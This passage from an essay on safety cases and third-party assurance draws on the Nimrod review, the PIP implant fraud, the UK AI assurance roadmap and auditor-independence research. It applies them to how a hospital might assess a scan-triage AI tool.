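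The Nimrod's recently completed safety case took nearly four years to produce and cost over £400,000, according to passages from Charles Haddon-Cave's official review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave found that those involved widely assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. But by the rule of three, even 30 years without a fatal fire would rule out only rates above about one every ten years. That calculation also assumes that conditions stayed the same, and the aircraft were ageing and flying more demanding missions.

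*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) reports that the military outsourced the Nimrod's safety case to the aircraft's manufacturers. The crews and engineers who worked with the aircraft had no part in it, and few knew it existed. When officials signed it off, 40% of the risks were still open or poorly controlled, including the one that destroyed the aircraft.

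He considers this a common problem. Military safety cases tended to argue that equipment was safe and neglected reasons why it might not be, which made them "self-fulfilling". Auditors checked the procedure more than the content. Lord Cullen had reported similar faults in railway safety cases after the Ladbroke Grove train crash of 1999. Large, complicated diagrams can make this problem worse, because they may impress readers without containing a good argument.

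The scan-triage company could easily make the same mistake. It might start from the claim that the tool is safe, cite the 5% miss rate, and describe its training process over a hundred pages. A reader could overlook that none of the test scans came from the hospital that wants to use the tool.

Haddon-Cave still called safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short, and having the people who operate and maintain the equipment help write them. For the hospital, that would mean involving the radiologists and the staff who run the scanners.

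Defenders also reply that bias can affect any method of approval, and that some critics wrongly assume engineers write the safety case only when the system is finished. The second reply is fair, but starting early doesn't remove the incentive to reach a favourable answer. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research showing that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to write a safety case free of this bias. Defenders do better to point to the search for defeaters, provided that the people searching gain nothing if the system passes.

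### Do safety cases improve decisions?

Nobody has good evidence on whether the money and effort spent on safety cases would do more good elsewhere. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, found very little research on the question. The most relevant study they found relied on published literature and interviews with practitioners. Other reports describe successful projects that used safety cases, but they don't show that those projects would have gone worse without them.

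It is difficult to test whether safety cases reduce accidents. A fair experiment would need many similar projects, some with safety cases and some without, and enough accidents to show a difference. Few companies publish their safety cases, and none would pay to develop the same aircraft twice for the sake of comparison. Habli and colleagues, who work at the university that developed AMLAS, warn that the field risks a "crisis of legitimacy" without better evidence.

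They also point out that most other safety methods have the same problem. The practical question is whether a safety case works better than an alternative, such as detailed rules for each type of product. Researchers could study parts of this question cheaply, for example by giving assessors the same evidence about a faulty system, either as a safety case or as test reports, and comparing how many find the fault with each. Until such studies are done, a hospital has reason to use a safety case to organise its evidence, but no reason to trust a tool more because its maker has written one.

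### Who judges the evidence?

The scan-triage company could face four kinds of assessor:

| Assessor | What it assesses | Who chooses and pays it |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator, such as the FDA | The device and the maker's evidence | The law assigns it; taxes and company fees pay for it |
| Notified body in the EU | The device's documents and the maker's quality system | The maker |
| Accredited certifier | Usually the company's management system | The company |
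| Private auditor | Whatever the contract covers | The company or the buyer |

A certificate for a management system can easily be mistaken for evidence about a product. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023, requires an organisation to set policies for managing AI, assign responsibilities, assess risks, and review and improve its work. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, including the competence of their auditors. National accreditation bodies check the certifiers. Britain's accreditation body, UKAS, says it is developing accreditation for this kind of certification.

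UKAS checks the certifier and the certifier checks the company, but none of them has to run the tool on any new scans. The company could hold a valid certificate while its tool missed 15% of cancers at the fourth hospital. In the safety case, the certificate would help support the claim that nobody changes the tool without a new test, but it would add almost nothing to the 8% claim.

The French company PIP filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone, although the notified body TÜV Rheinland had certified its quality system. PIP hid the material before announced inspections, and French officials discovered the fraud in 2010. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that the rules of the time gave notified bodies no general duty to examine devices or make unannounced visits. The Medical Device Regulation now requires unannounced visits. Most companies don't cheat, but even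 an honest company can keep good records for a tool that generalises badly.

### Britain's roadmap and the American audit laws

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the British AI assurance market, which was worth about £1 billion in 2024. It describes the quality of their services as unclear. The government considered three ways to improve quality: certifying individual professionals, certifying procedures such as bias audits, and accrediting whole firms. It chose to begin with professionals because it considered the market too immature for the other two. A group of professional and industry bodies will first write a code of ethics and a list of necessary skills.

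Certifying AI products is outside the roadmap's scope. If the plan succeeds, the fourth hospital will find it easier to hire a competent assessor, but there will still be no British certificate showing that a tool generalises. Some firms do test products. The British Standards Institution, for example, offers a service that examines a system's algorithms, models and data sets.

Illinois and California passed laws on AI audits in 2026. The value of a legally required audit to a buyer depends on what the auditor has to examine. An auditor who checks whether a company followed its own safety procedures provides much the same kind of evidence as a management-system certificate. To provide evidence about generalisation, the auditor would have to test the system on new cases or examine tests that someone else had properly run.

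### Independence, skills and access

An assessor has a reason to be lenient if its client can replace it. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India, published in 2013. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For about half of the factories in the experiment, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and their factories reduced their pollution. This is better evidence than a company's assurance that its auditor is independent, but it has two limitations. The researchers made several changes at once, so the result doesn't show which mattered most, and measuring factory pollution is simpler than judging a neural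 network.

An independent assessor is of little use without the right skills. Assessing the scan-triage tool requires an understanding of machine learning, statistics and radiology, and few people know all three. British assurance firms told the government that they struggle to find suitable staff, and that they train people in-house because little of the available training is useful to auditors. A team can combine these skills, but a small firm may not be able to afford a team.

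Assessors also need information that companies are often reluctant to share, such as training data and the model itself. The UK government suggests agreeing on rules for what to share, and using secure computer systems where an assessor can examine a model without copying it. The access an assessor needs depends on the question. An assessor can measure the miss rate by running the tool on new scans, without seeing its parameters or training data. With only the company's documents, the assessor can find faults in the argument but can't check the result. To find out whether some test scans were also in the training set, the assessor needs records of the training data.

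The hospital can arrange much of this itself. It owns the archive, so it can choose scans that the company has never seen. It could pay an outside statistician a fixed fee to hold the locked tool and run the test, much as an outside firm held the software in the IDx-DR trial. It should also find a radiologist who had no part in choosing the tool and ask them to argue against using it.
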